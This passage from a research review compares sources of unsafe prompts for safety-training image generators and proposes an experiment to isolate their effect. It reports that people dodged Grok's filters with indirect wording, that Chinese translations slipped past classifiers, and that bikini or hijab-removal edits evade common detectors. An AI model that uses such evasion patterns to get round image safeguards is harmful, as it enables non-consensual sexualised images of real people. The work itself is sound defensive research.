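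Tags were common among Stable Diffusion users in 2022, probably for at least two reasons. Early generators often produced the wrong image from a complicated sentence, but a list of short phrases can work even if the model handles grammar poorly. Members of the Discord server could also see one another's prompts beside the results, so a phrase that seemed to improve a picture could spread quickly. Unsafe Diffusion's template imitates this style.

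The stock phrases do not seem to make I2P's images harmful. Schramowski and colleagues saw no apparent connection between the prompts' most frequent words and inappropriate images. A model trained only on plain captions might still have trouble with the tags, because they change the text around the harmful part.

### How prompts change with the generator

People write prompts differently when a generator follows more of what they ask for. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), Jahani, Manning and colleagues tested this with 1,893 people in December 2023. Each participant had at least ten attempts to reproduce a target picture, using either OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3. The researchers assigned the models at random and did not tell participants which one they had.

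The DALL-E 3 users' prompts were 24% longer on average than the other group's, and the gap grew over successive attempts. Nouns and adjectives made up nearly the same share of the text in both groups, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding.

The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. This produced about half the improvement that the DALL-E 3 users had achieved, and the other half came from how those users had changed their prompts. The longer prompts gave no clear benefit on DALL-E 2.

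The targets were harmless pictures, such as business images and architectural photographs, and the overall improvement was modest, about 0.19 standard deviations. But if people seeking harmful images adapt in the same way, running prompts from 2022 on a newer generator will underestimate what those people can get from it.

The experiment also included a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before the image model received it. This rewriting was the default for developers using DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's programming interface, and users could not see the new text. GPT-4 often added details or slightly changed the meaning, which removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage in the copying task.

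When a language model rewrites users' requests before they reach the image model, what counts as a realistic prompt depends on which part of the system receives it. A filter that checks what users type needs examples in users' own wording. But the image model receives the rewritten text, so machine-written captions may resemble its real input more closely than a log of what people typed. Ideally, a developer of such a system would keep both versions of each request.

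### Rewriting tags as sentences

Leng and colleagues tested how the style of a prompt affects the rate of unsafe images. They rewrote Unsafe Diffusion's 30 template prompts by hand as long, complex sentences. They kept each subject and its action but described the scene and objects in more detail, including harmful detail. Seven generators then produced ten images for each version.

The results below use the image classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion*. The last five models combine image generation with a language model's text processing.

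| Generator | Unsafe images, tag style | Unsafe images, long sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 41.0% | 38.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 43.0% | 33.7% |
| Bagel | 62.0% | 61.3% |
| Janus | 39.0% | 31.3% |
| Janus Pro | 70.0% | 65.7% |
| TokenFlow | 39.7% | 39.7% |
| VILA-U | 60.7% | 44.3% |

The rate fell for six of the generators and stayed the same for TokenFlow. It also fell for two more models tested separately, from 49% to 35% on FLUX.1-schnell and from 4.3% to 1.0% on DALL-E 2, which has its own filters. This is surprising because the rewrites added harmful detail. The rate may have fallen because a longer description gives the model more to draw, which makes the harmful part less prominent.

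Some of the changes may be noise, because there were only 30 prompts and the classifier agreed with people on 73.5% of a sample of images. Leng and colleagues also used OpenAI's moderation tool, which agreed with people 89.2% of the time. In those results, reported after a separate filter had blocked some of the images, the rate again fell for six generators but rose for Bagel, from 26.7% to 32.7%.

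The rewriting changed length, grammar and detail together, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. But the form of a prompt can change the unsafe rate considerably even when the subject and action stay the same. For VILA-U, the rate changed by 16 percentage points.

Language made an even larger difference. When the team translated the long sentences into Chinese, the two Stable Diffusion models produced images that were damaged or unrelated to the prompt, and OpenAI's tool flagged none of them. VILA-U still produced unsafe images 24% of the time.

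### SafetyBPO's varied prompts

One way to prepare for changes in wording is to train on several versions of each request. Wu, Zhu and Zhang (2026) do this in *SafetyBPO*, a method that trains image generators on both preferred and rejected examples.

Their procedure starts from a concept, as CoProV2's does, but a language model first lists "triggers" for it. Scene triggers are places where the concept typically appears, attribute triggers describe what it looks like, and action triggers describe what people do. For "fight", these might be a car park, torn shirts and shoving. The model then combines the triggers into a detailed prompt that contains the concept word.

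Next, a language model writes four safe versions and chooses the best. It has to keep the length, the level of detail and any harmless parts of the scene. This should produce more closely matched pairs than CoProV2's instructions, which don't ask for any of that. But the model also has to write a "completely positive, wholesome description", so the safe prompts may still be too cheerful.

Finally, the language model writes variations of each harmful and safe pair. It changes the number, arrangement, appearance and positions of people and objects, as well as the background or atmosphere. The stated aim is to reduce overfitting and make the trained model more robust to "prompt shifts in real-world scenarios".

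Most of these edits change the scene rather than the form of the request. The instructions ask for detailed text about as long as the original, so they are unlikely to produce a short command or a misspelled list of tags. Yet the test prompts printed in *SafetyBPO* include long lists of film and camera terms, and some are barely readable strings of words. The supplement reports that IP on I2P fell from 0.38 to 0.11, but its ablation compares parts of the training loss rather than kinds of prompt, so it cannot show how much the varied wording helped.

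### What people asked Grok for

The best public evidence on recent misuse comes from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X can ask Grok in a post to edit a picture, and the result appears publicly. In late December 2025, many people used it to undress or sexualise others in photographs.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering by subject. A language model classified at least a quarter of them as requests for images. About 95% of the mentions were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person addressing Grok had not written the original post. Common words in the image requests included "her", "put", "remove" and "bikini".

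Bouchaud also collected 20,000 images that Grok had generated for about 8,500 users. A vision-language model found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or swimwear, and a manual check of 100 images supported the result. Because Bouchaud did not search for harmful content, these figures give some indication of frequency, which I2P cannot. However, they cover only one service during one week, in the middle of a trend.

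The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) reports that Grok generated around 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, 23,000 of which probably depicted minors. This source is an entry in a database of AI incidents and does not represent the OECD's official view.

Some images of people in bikinis were not abusive. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* observed that adult content creators seemed to be behind a sizeable part of the visible feed. A small group can also distort the picture of what users want. *Grok’d*, by the research organisation Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), reports that prolific posters were responsible for a substantial share of the abuse on X. These people would have much more weight in a count of requests than in a count of users.

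Grok may also be unusual. CIR notes that there was far less visible abuse of ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, which have stricter safeguards. This is weak evidence about how often their users attempt abuse, because requests made in a private chat don't appear in a public feed.

### Wording changes when filters change

The requests to Grok were blunt at first because blunt requests worked. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from AI Forensics, which also published Bouchaud's study, says that simple prompts were enough and that users did not need to get around any safeguards.

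On 6 January, Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* (2026) reported that X seemed to be blocking certain prompts, but that users were still making requests in modified or indirect language. Copyleaks sells tools for detecting AI content, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. By 13 and 14 January, AI Forensics found that fewer than 10% of Grok's images on X showed people in minimal clothing, down from about half.

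Months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described a WIRED investigation, which found that users of Grok's separate image and video tool still frequently avoided explicit terms to get past the filters. Researchers told WIRED that filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people.

A prompt set's wording can therefore go out of date within weeks, even if the generator stays the same. CoProV2's captions name the harm, which makes them closer to the direct wording of the early requests. Implicit prompts may be closer to what people type once a filter starts blocking the obvious words. If a developer collects prompts just before adding a filter, the set will be a good record of earlier requests, but the filter will change what people type.

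### Text without the photograph

Prompt sets such as I2P and CoProV2 contain only text, but a request to edit a photograph includes both the photograph and an instruction. Newer image models can take both and redraw the scene while keeping the person recognisable. The instruction may be only a few words long and may not mention who the person is or where they are.

Without the photograph, it is often impossible to tell whether such a request is harmful. Asking for a different outfit is ordinary when the picture shows the user but can be abusive when it shows a stranger. A text-only generator given the same words would invent a person, so the image would not violate anyone's privacy. Adding thousands of these instructions to a set like CoProV2 would make its wording more realistic but leave out the main harm.

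Prompts about public figures do not fill the gap, because only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed public figures. Most of the others probably showed ordinary users or minor influencers.

The usual classifiers would also miss much of this abuse. NudeNet, when set to count only exposed genitalia, would pass a picture of someone in a bikini. AI Forensics gives the example of an edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab, and the result could look like an ordinary portrait.

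Safety preference pairs for an editing model would need a source photograph $s$ as well as a prompt and two images. The network would take $s$ as an additional input when predicting the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, p, s)$, and the rest of the preference loss could stay the same. The safe image might be the original photograph or a harmless edit of it.

A developer could build such pairs without abusing anyone by using pictures of consenting adults or invented people. But neither the picture nor the instruction shows whether the person pictured agreed to the edit. A model trained to refuse to change a stranger's clothes would also refuse the same edit for a user who uploaded a picture of themselves, unless the service could check for consent in some other way.

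## Does the source of the prompts change the trained model?

Unrealistic training prompts would matter little if the trained model handled realistic requests just as well. The most direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained *AlignGuard* on machine-written prompts from CoProV2 and tested it on I2P and Unsafe Diffusion, two sets collected mainly from people's writing. They also tested it on 8,000 prompts about 200 concepts that are not in CoProV2. The table gives the IP before and after training.

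| Test prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoProV2, test prompts | 0.51 → 0.07 | 0.51 → 0.12 | 0.49 → 0.09 |
| 200 new concepts | 0.41 → 0.06 | Not reported | 0.45 → 0.06 |
| I2P | 0.36 → 0.11 | 0.35 → 0.12 | 0.31 → 0.08 |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 0.52 → 0.16 | 0.55 → 0.17 | 0.47 → 0.11 |

Most of the protection carried over to other prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the IP fell by 69% on both I2P and Unsafe Diffusion, compared with 86% on CoProV2's own test prompts. It fell by 85% on prompts about the 200 new concepts. The same language model probably wrote those prompts from the same instructions. If so, new subjects hardly weakened the protection, while prompts from a different source weakened it somewhat.

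False alarms explain little of this gap on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Ordinary photo captions have an IP of about 0.06, and subtracting that from every IP value gives reductions of 98% on CoProV2, 83% on I2P and 78% on Unsafe Diffusion. CoProV2's lead over I2P shrinks only slightly, and its lead over Unsafe Diffusion grows from 17 points to about 20. For SDXL, the same calculation gives 93%, 92% and 88%, which nearly closes the gap with I2P but leaves a gap of about 5 points with Unsafe Diffusion. The calculation assumes the same false-alarm rate for every model and prompt set, which is only roughly true.

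The results on I2P and Unsafe Diffusion also depend entirely on classifiers. Liu and colleagues asked 23 volunteers to judge images from 70 prompts, but all the unsafe prompts in that study came from CoProV2.

### Are prompts from people simply harder?

The gap might not come from training if I2P and Unsafe Diffusion prompts are harder for every safety method to handle. Liu and colleagues tested three other methods on the same prompts, none of them trained on CoProV2's captions. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) steers each image away from harmful content during generation and requires no training. ESD-u and UCE erase concepts, which in this test were just the names of the seven harm categories. The table shows how much each method reduced the IP of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

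| Method | What it used | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | No training | 47% | 47% | 42% |
| ESD-u | Seven category names | 57% | 31% | 60% |
| UCE | Seven category names | 35% | 17% | 27% |
| *AlignGuard* | CoProV2 prompts and images | 86% | 69% | 69% |

I2P seems harder for the two erasure methods, perhaps because so many of its prompts are implicit. Unsafe Diffusion is not much harder in general. Compared with their results on CoProV2, the other three methods did between 8 points worse and 3 points better on it, while *AlignGuard* did 17 points worse. Some of *AlignGuard*'s drop probably comes from training on a different kind of prompt, but the evidence is indirect, and the table has only one result for each method on each prompt set.

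### Preference pairs built from user prompts

Ruan and colleagues trained models with their method, SC-DPO, on SCP-10K, whose harmful prompts came from DiffusionDB. They compared it with *AlignGuard*, under its earlier name SafetyDPO, on sexual prompts from I2P and another collection, NSFW-56K. All the methods started from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Method | Source of training prompts | IP, I2P sexual | IP, NSFW-56K |
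|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | 31.90% | 57.05% |
| SafetyDPO | Language model | 10.53% | 19.80% |
| ESD-u | None, erases a concept | 5.05% | 14.05% |
| RECE | None, erases a concept | 4.70% | 13.70% |
| SC-DPO | Stable Diffusion users | 4.40% | 13.65% |

SC-DPO's IP on I2P's sexual prompts was less than half of SafetyDPO's, possibly because user prompts make better training data. But a developer evidently doesn't need user prompts to get a result this low on sexual content. RECE, which edits some of the model's weights directly, came within 0.3 points of SC-DPO on both tests without thousands of preference pairs.

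SC-DPO also differs from *AlignGuard* in almost every other part of the training:

- **Loss:** SC-DPO chooses the preferred image by quality minus a penalty for harm, and gives extra training to pairs that the model learns slowly.
- **Images:** SC-DPO's safe images are edited copies of the unsafe ones, whereas *AlignGuard* generates its two images separately.
- **Clean data:** SCP-10K includes 3,000 pairs from harmless prompts.
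- **Training run:** SC-DPO trains for 15,000 steps, whereas *AlignGuard* trains seven small experts for 2,000 steps each and merges them.

Any of these could account for the difference. When Ruan and colleagues changed only the weight of the harm penalty, the IP on I2P ranged from 0.21 to 0.26. *SafetyBPO* reports a much wider range on I2P, with an IP between 0.17 and 0.34 when only parts of the loss were switched on and 0.11 with the full loss. *AlignGuard* also reached 0.11 on I2P, with different machine-written prompts and a different loss.

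The ranking of the two methods also depends on what counts as nudity. On NSFW-56K, NudeNet detected 303 exposed body parts in SC-DPO's images and 470 in SafetyDPO's, but SC-DPO's lead comes entirely from feet, bellies and armpits. SafetyDPO's images had fewer detections of breasts, genitalia and buttocks, with 37 against SC-DPO's 68. On I2P's sexual prompts, SC-DPO had fewer detections of those parts, with 4 against 30.

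Ruan and colleagues do not compare the two methods on other kinds of harm. Their seven-category test on I2P leaves out SafetyDPO. In that test, SC-DPO has an IP of 14.61% for sexual content instead of 4.40%, probably because the test uses different classifiers.

In that test, SC-DPO lowered the IP in six categories but raised it for illegal activity, from 10.18% to 19.81%. A shortage of prompts about crime in SCP-10K can't fully explain this increase, because the IP for illegal activity also rose with SLD (11.14%), ESD-u (13.76%) and UCE (15.68%), none of which used SCP-10K.

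The starting figure looks doubtful too. Han and Lee measured 33% for I2P's illegal-activity prompts on the same base model, and Schramowski and colleagues measured 34% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. If the true starting rate was about a third, 19.81% would be an improvement. The reported rise is therefore weak evidence that training on user prompts made the model worse at anything.

### More pairs did not steadily help

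The size of a prompt set matters when comparing sources, because a language model can write far more prompts than red-teamers can. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of size by retraining Stable Diffusion 1.5 on parts of CoProV2. Lower FID and higher CLIPScore are better.

| Share of the data | Approximate number of pairs | IP | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,570 | 0.10 | 72.87 | 27.30 |
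| 25% | 3,920 | 0.16 | 71.91 | 27.34 |
| 50% | 7,850 | 0.17 | 72.76 | 27.20 |
| 100% | 15,690 | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

The full dataset gave the lowest IP, but the smallest came second, and IP was higher with 50% of the data than with 10%. These results only partly support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that performance falls as the dataset shrinks. They report one result for each size, so readers can't tell how much of the pattern is chance. If every run had the same number of steps, the 10% run would also have used each pair ten times as often as the full run.

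CLIPScore stays near 27 while the number of pairs grows fivefold, then jumps to 32 when the number doubles, which suggests that something besides the amount of data changed. FID hardly changes, so the smaller datasets do not seem to have ruined the images. The smaller runs may have used a different training setup or method of calculating the score.

A similar discrepancy appears when Liu and colleagues vary $\beta$, the constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to a pair. At their usual value of 5,000, this test gives an IP of 0.16 on CoProV2, 0.16 on I2P and 0.23 on Unsafe Diffusion, while their main results at the same value are 0.07, 0.11 and 0.16. They do not explain the difference. The test may have used a single expert for all seven categories, since they elsewhere report an average of 0.16 for such an expert. If so, merging separate experts reduced the IP on I2P from 0.16 to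 0.11 with no change to the prompts.

The expert's size also matters. Raising its rank from 4 to 8, which increases its number of extra weights, lowered the IP on CoProV2 from 0.07 to 0.03 but slightly reduced picture quality.

In the 10% run, about 1,570 pairs brought the IP down to 0.10, so I2P and Adversarial Nibbler, with a few thousand prompts each, might still be large enough to train on.

### Reinforcement learning without stored pairs

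Developers can also use unsafe prompts in reinforcement learning. The model generates images during training, a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring results more likely. This requires prompts but no stored pairs. Because the images always come from the current model, the training can respond to weaknesses that remain or that appear during training.

*SafeDiffusion-R1* applies this to Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each prompt, the model draws a group of images, 16 in the main experiments. The program converts each image and its prompt into embeddings, $z_I$ and $z_T$. If the prompt seems unsafe, the program shifts its embedding in a safer direction before comparing the two:

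$$r = z_I \cdot \frac{z_T + \alpha v}{\lVert z_T + \alpha v \rVert}$$

Here $v$ is a direction that points from a few descriptions of explicit images towards a few descriptions of safe ones, and $\alpha$, set to 0.5, controls the size of the shift. An image scores well if it matches a safer version of the request. The program then compares each score with the average for its group,

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{s + \delta}$$

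where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The training makes images with a positive $A_k$ more likely. If a prompt produces only harmless images, the comparison can still favour some of them, but it no longer contrasts a safe image with an unsafe one.

The training used about 1,900 unsafe prompts, all requests for nudity written by the chatbot Grok, and over 7,100 harmless prompts about the number, colour and position of objects. On I2P, the share of images that Q16 flagged fell from 48.9% to 18.1%, and for violent prompts from 46.3% to 17.3%. Training on machine-written prompts about one kind of harm thus gave considerable protection against user-written prompts about several kinds.

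The scoring method strongly affected this result. When *SafeDiffusion-R1* built the direction from unsafe descriptions alone, the overall rate on I2P was 33.4%.

One version of the method nearly provides a comparison of prompt sources. It replaces the Grok prompts with more than 30,000 from the SafetyDPO dataset. That number is consistent with CoProV2's 15,690 training pairs if it counts both safe and unsafe prompts. Nudity appeared in 0.5% of this version's images, and the model scored 48.8 on GenEval, the test of objects, colours and arrangements.

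But that version also uses much longer lists of safe and unsafe descriptions, and varied descriptions alone can badly damage the model. A run that kept the Grok prompts and changed only the descriptions scored 10.8 on GenEval, compared with 42.1 for the base model. The effect of the new prompts therefore can't be separated from that of the new descriptions. Language models also wrote both sets of prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how prompts from users would affect the model.

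Han and Lee did train on user-written prompts. They took 1,400 from I2P, 200 for each harm category, and added 1,400 ordinary photo captions. They leave the image generator unchanged and train a small controller that watches the image take shape. Every few steps, the controller adjusts the predicted noise:

$$\tilde\epsilon_t = \epsilon_t - \kappa\, a_t\, d_t$$

The generator's usual prediction is $\epsilon_t$, and $d_t$ is the part of it that the prompt and a harmful concept both shift in the same direction. The constant $\kappa$ is 3, and the controller sets $a_t$ between 0, which leaves the image unchanged, and 1. The controller's reward increases when the image becomes safer and decreases when it intervenes too strongly. The reward also increases when the final image looks good and matches the prompt.

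On 647 other I2P prompts, the IP fell from 0.41 to 0.21 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 0.42 to 0.19 for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and from 0.44 to 0.23 for Stable Diffusion 3.

Training on I2P did not give the controller much of an advantage on I2P. SAFREE, which needs no training, also reached an IP of 0.21 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. *AlignGuard* reduced the IP on I2P by 69% without seeing any I2P prompts, whereas the controller reduced it by 49%. However, *AlignGuard* changes the generator itself and the two studies used different classifiers, so these results don't show that machine-written prompts are better. The controller's schedule alone had a large effect on its IP, which was 0.17 when the controller acted at every step, 0.21 at every fifth step and 0.34 at every sixth.

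### Training and testing on the same source

Han and Lee made sure that no prompt appeared in both their training and test sets, but that does not make the test fully independent. I2P's prompts come from one server in one year, and many end in the same stock phrases. If a user revised a prompt several times, one version could be in the training set and another in the test set.

Suppose a share $c$ of the test prompts are near copies of training prompts. The measured IP is then

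$$m = c\, m_{\text{copy}} + (1 - c)\, m_{\text{new}}$$

If a fifth of the test prompts are near copies with an IP of 0.05, and the IP for new prompts is 0.25, the measured IP is 0.21. A developer would think the model safer than it is on unfamiliar requests. Nobody has published the share of near copies in Han and Lee's split, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

One way to reduce it is to put all of one person's prompts on the same side of the split, which is possible with DiffusionDB because it records a hash of each username. Another is to group prompts with similar embeddings and keep each group together. Testing on a different source, as Liu and colleagues did with I2P, is a stronger check, but SCP-10K and I2P would not count as separate sources because both draw on the same Discord server.

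The classifiers used for training and testing can overlap too. Han and Lee trained their controller with NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation tool and used both again in their main test, so the controller might have learned to exploit the classifiers' mistakes. They therefore repeated the test with Q16, which they hadn't used in training. The IP fell from 0.43 to 0.20, almost the same as in the main test. SC-DPO's training and test prompts are less cleanly separated, because its penalty model was trained partly on images generated from I2P prompts.

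A same-source test is still useful to a company that trains on its own logs, since the company wants to know how the model will handle more requests from the same users. It makes sense for such a company to train on older requests and test on newer ones, which also shows how quickly the prompts go out of date.

### An experiment that would isolate the source

No published study appears to have varied only the source of the prompts. Lei and colleagues compared three language models as prompt writers, but they judged the text and did not train an image generator on each model's prompts. *No Safe Dose* studied a different question, but its design would suit this one. It trained image generators for 100,000 steps under each of seven conditions that differed in the composition of the training data. The final training losses were nearly equal, between 0.046 and 0.051, so loss would be a poor way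 to compare safety. A study of prompt sources would likewise have to test the generated images.

Such a study could compare prompts from DiffusionDB, CoProV2 and Adversarial Nibbler. Adversarial Nibbler would limit the size of the study. *From Seed to Harvest* took 250 of its prompts for each of hate, sexual content and violence, so a researcher could train on 200 from each category and keep 50 for testing. The other two sources would supply the same numbers. Three pairs for each prompt would give 1,800 pairs per source, slightly more than in *AlignGuard*'s 10% run.

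Every step after choosing the prompts should be identical across prompt sources. The same generator produces the unsafe images, people confirm that they are harmful, and the same editing procedure turns each into a safe image. Editing the images avoids having to rewrite the prompts, and rewriting works badly for implicit prompts. The loss, the number of training steps and the size of the LoRA also stay fixed.

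Repeating the training five times for each source would show how much the results vary by chance. Liu and colleagues needed about two hours on one GPU to train an expert for Stable Diffusion, so 15 runs of that length would take about 30 hours, plus the time to generate and check the images.

The sources differ in how often their prompts produce unsafe images, and confirming that each image is unsafe removes that difference. The researcher should therefore also run a version that takes the same number of prompts from each source, generates one image per prompt and keeps every image, as CoProV2 does. The checked version would test the effect of wording and subject matter, and the unchecked version would show what a developer gets by using each source as it is.

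Each trained model would then face the held-back prompts from all three sources. Write $m_{ij}$ for the IP of a model trained on source $i$ and tested on source $j$, with $U$ for user-written prompts and $M$ for machine-written ones. The advantage of testing on the training source is

$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(m_{UM} + m_{MU}) - (m_{UU} + m_{MM})\big]$$

If $H$ is above zero, models do better on the kind of prompt they trained on. The formula cancels out the effect of one test set being harder for every model, or one training set being better on every test.

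*AlignGuard* provides two of the four numbers, 0.07 for $m_{MM}$ and 0.11 for $m_{MU}$. Nobody has trained the same method on user-written prompts to get the other two. If a model trained that way scored 0.07 on user-written prompts and 0.11 on machine-written ones, $H$ would be 0.04 and the source would matter. If those two scores were swapped, $H$ would be zero and I2P would just be the harder test.

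Detecting a difference of 0.04 in IP takes more than 150 test images. With one image for each of 150 prompts and an IP of 0.10, the margin of error is about 0.05 either way. Generating ten images per prompt would reduce it, although images from the same prompt are not fully independent. DiffusionDB and CoProV2 could also supply much larger test sets than Adversarial Nibbler can. Testing on Unsafe Diffusion, without the Lexica prompts that overlap with DiffusionDB, would show how the three models compare on prompts that don't closely resemble any of their training prompts.

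The study should also test harmless requests, including some that closely resemble the training prompts, because if it measured only IP, the training set that damaged its model most would look best. Asking detailed questions about each picture, as Yousaf and colleagues did, would show whether the three models still get objects, counts and relationships right.
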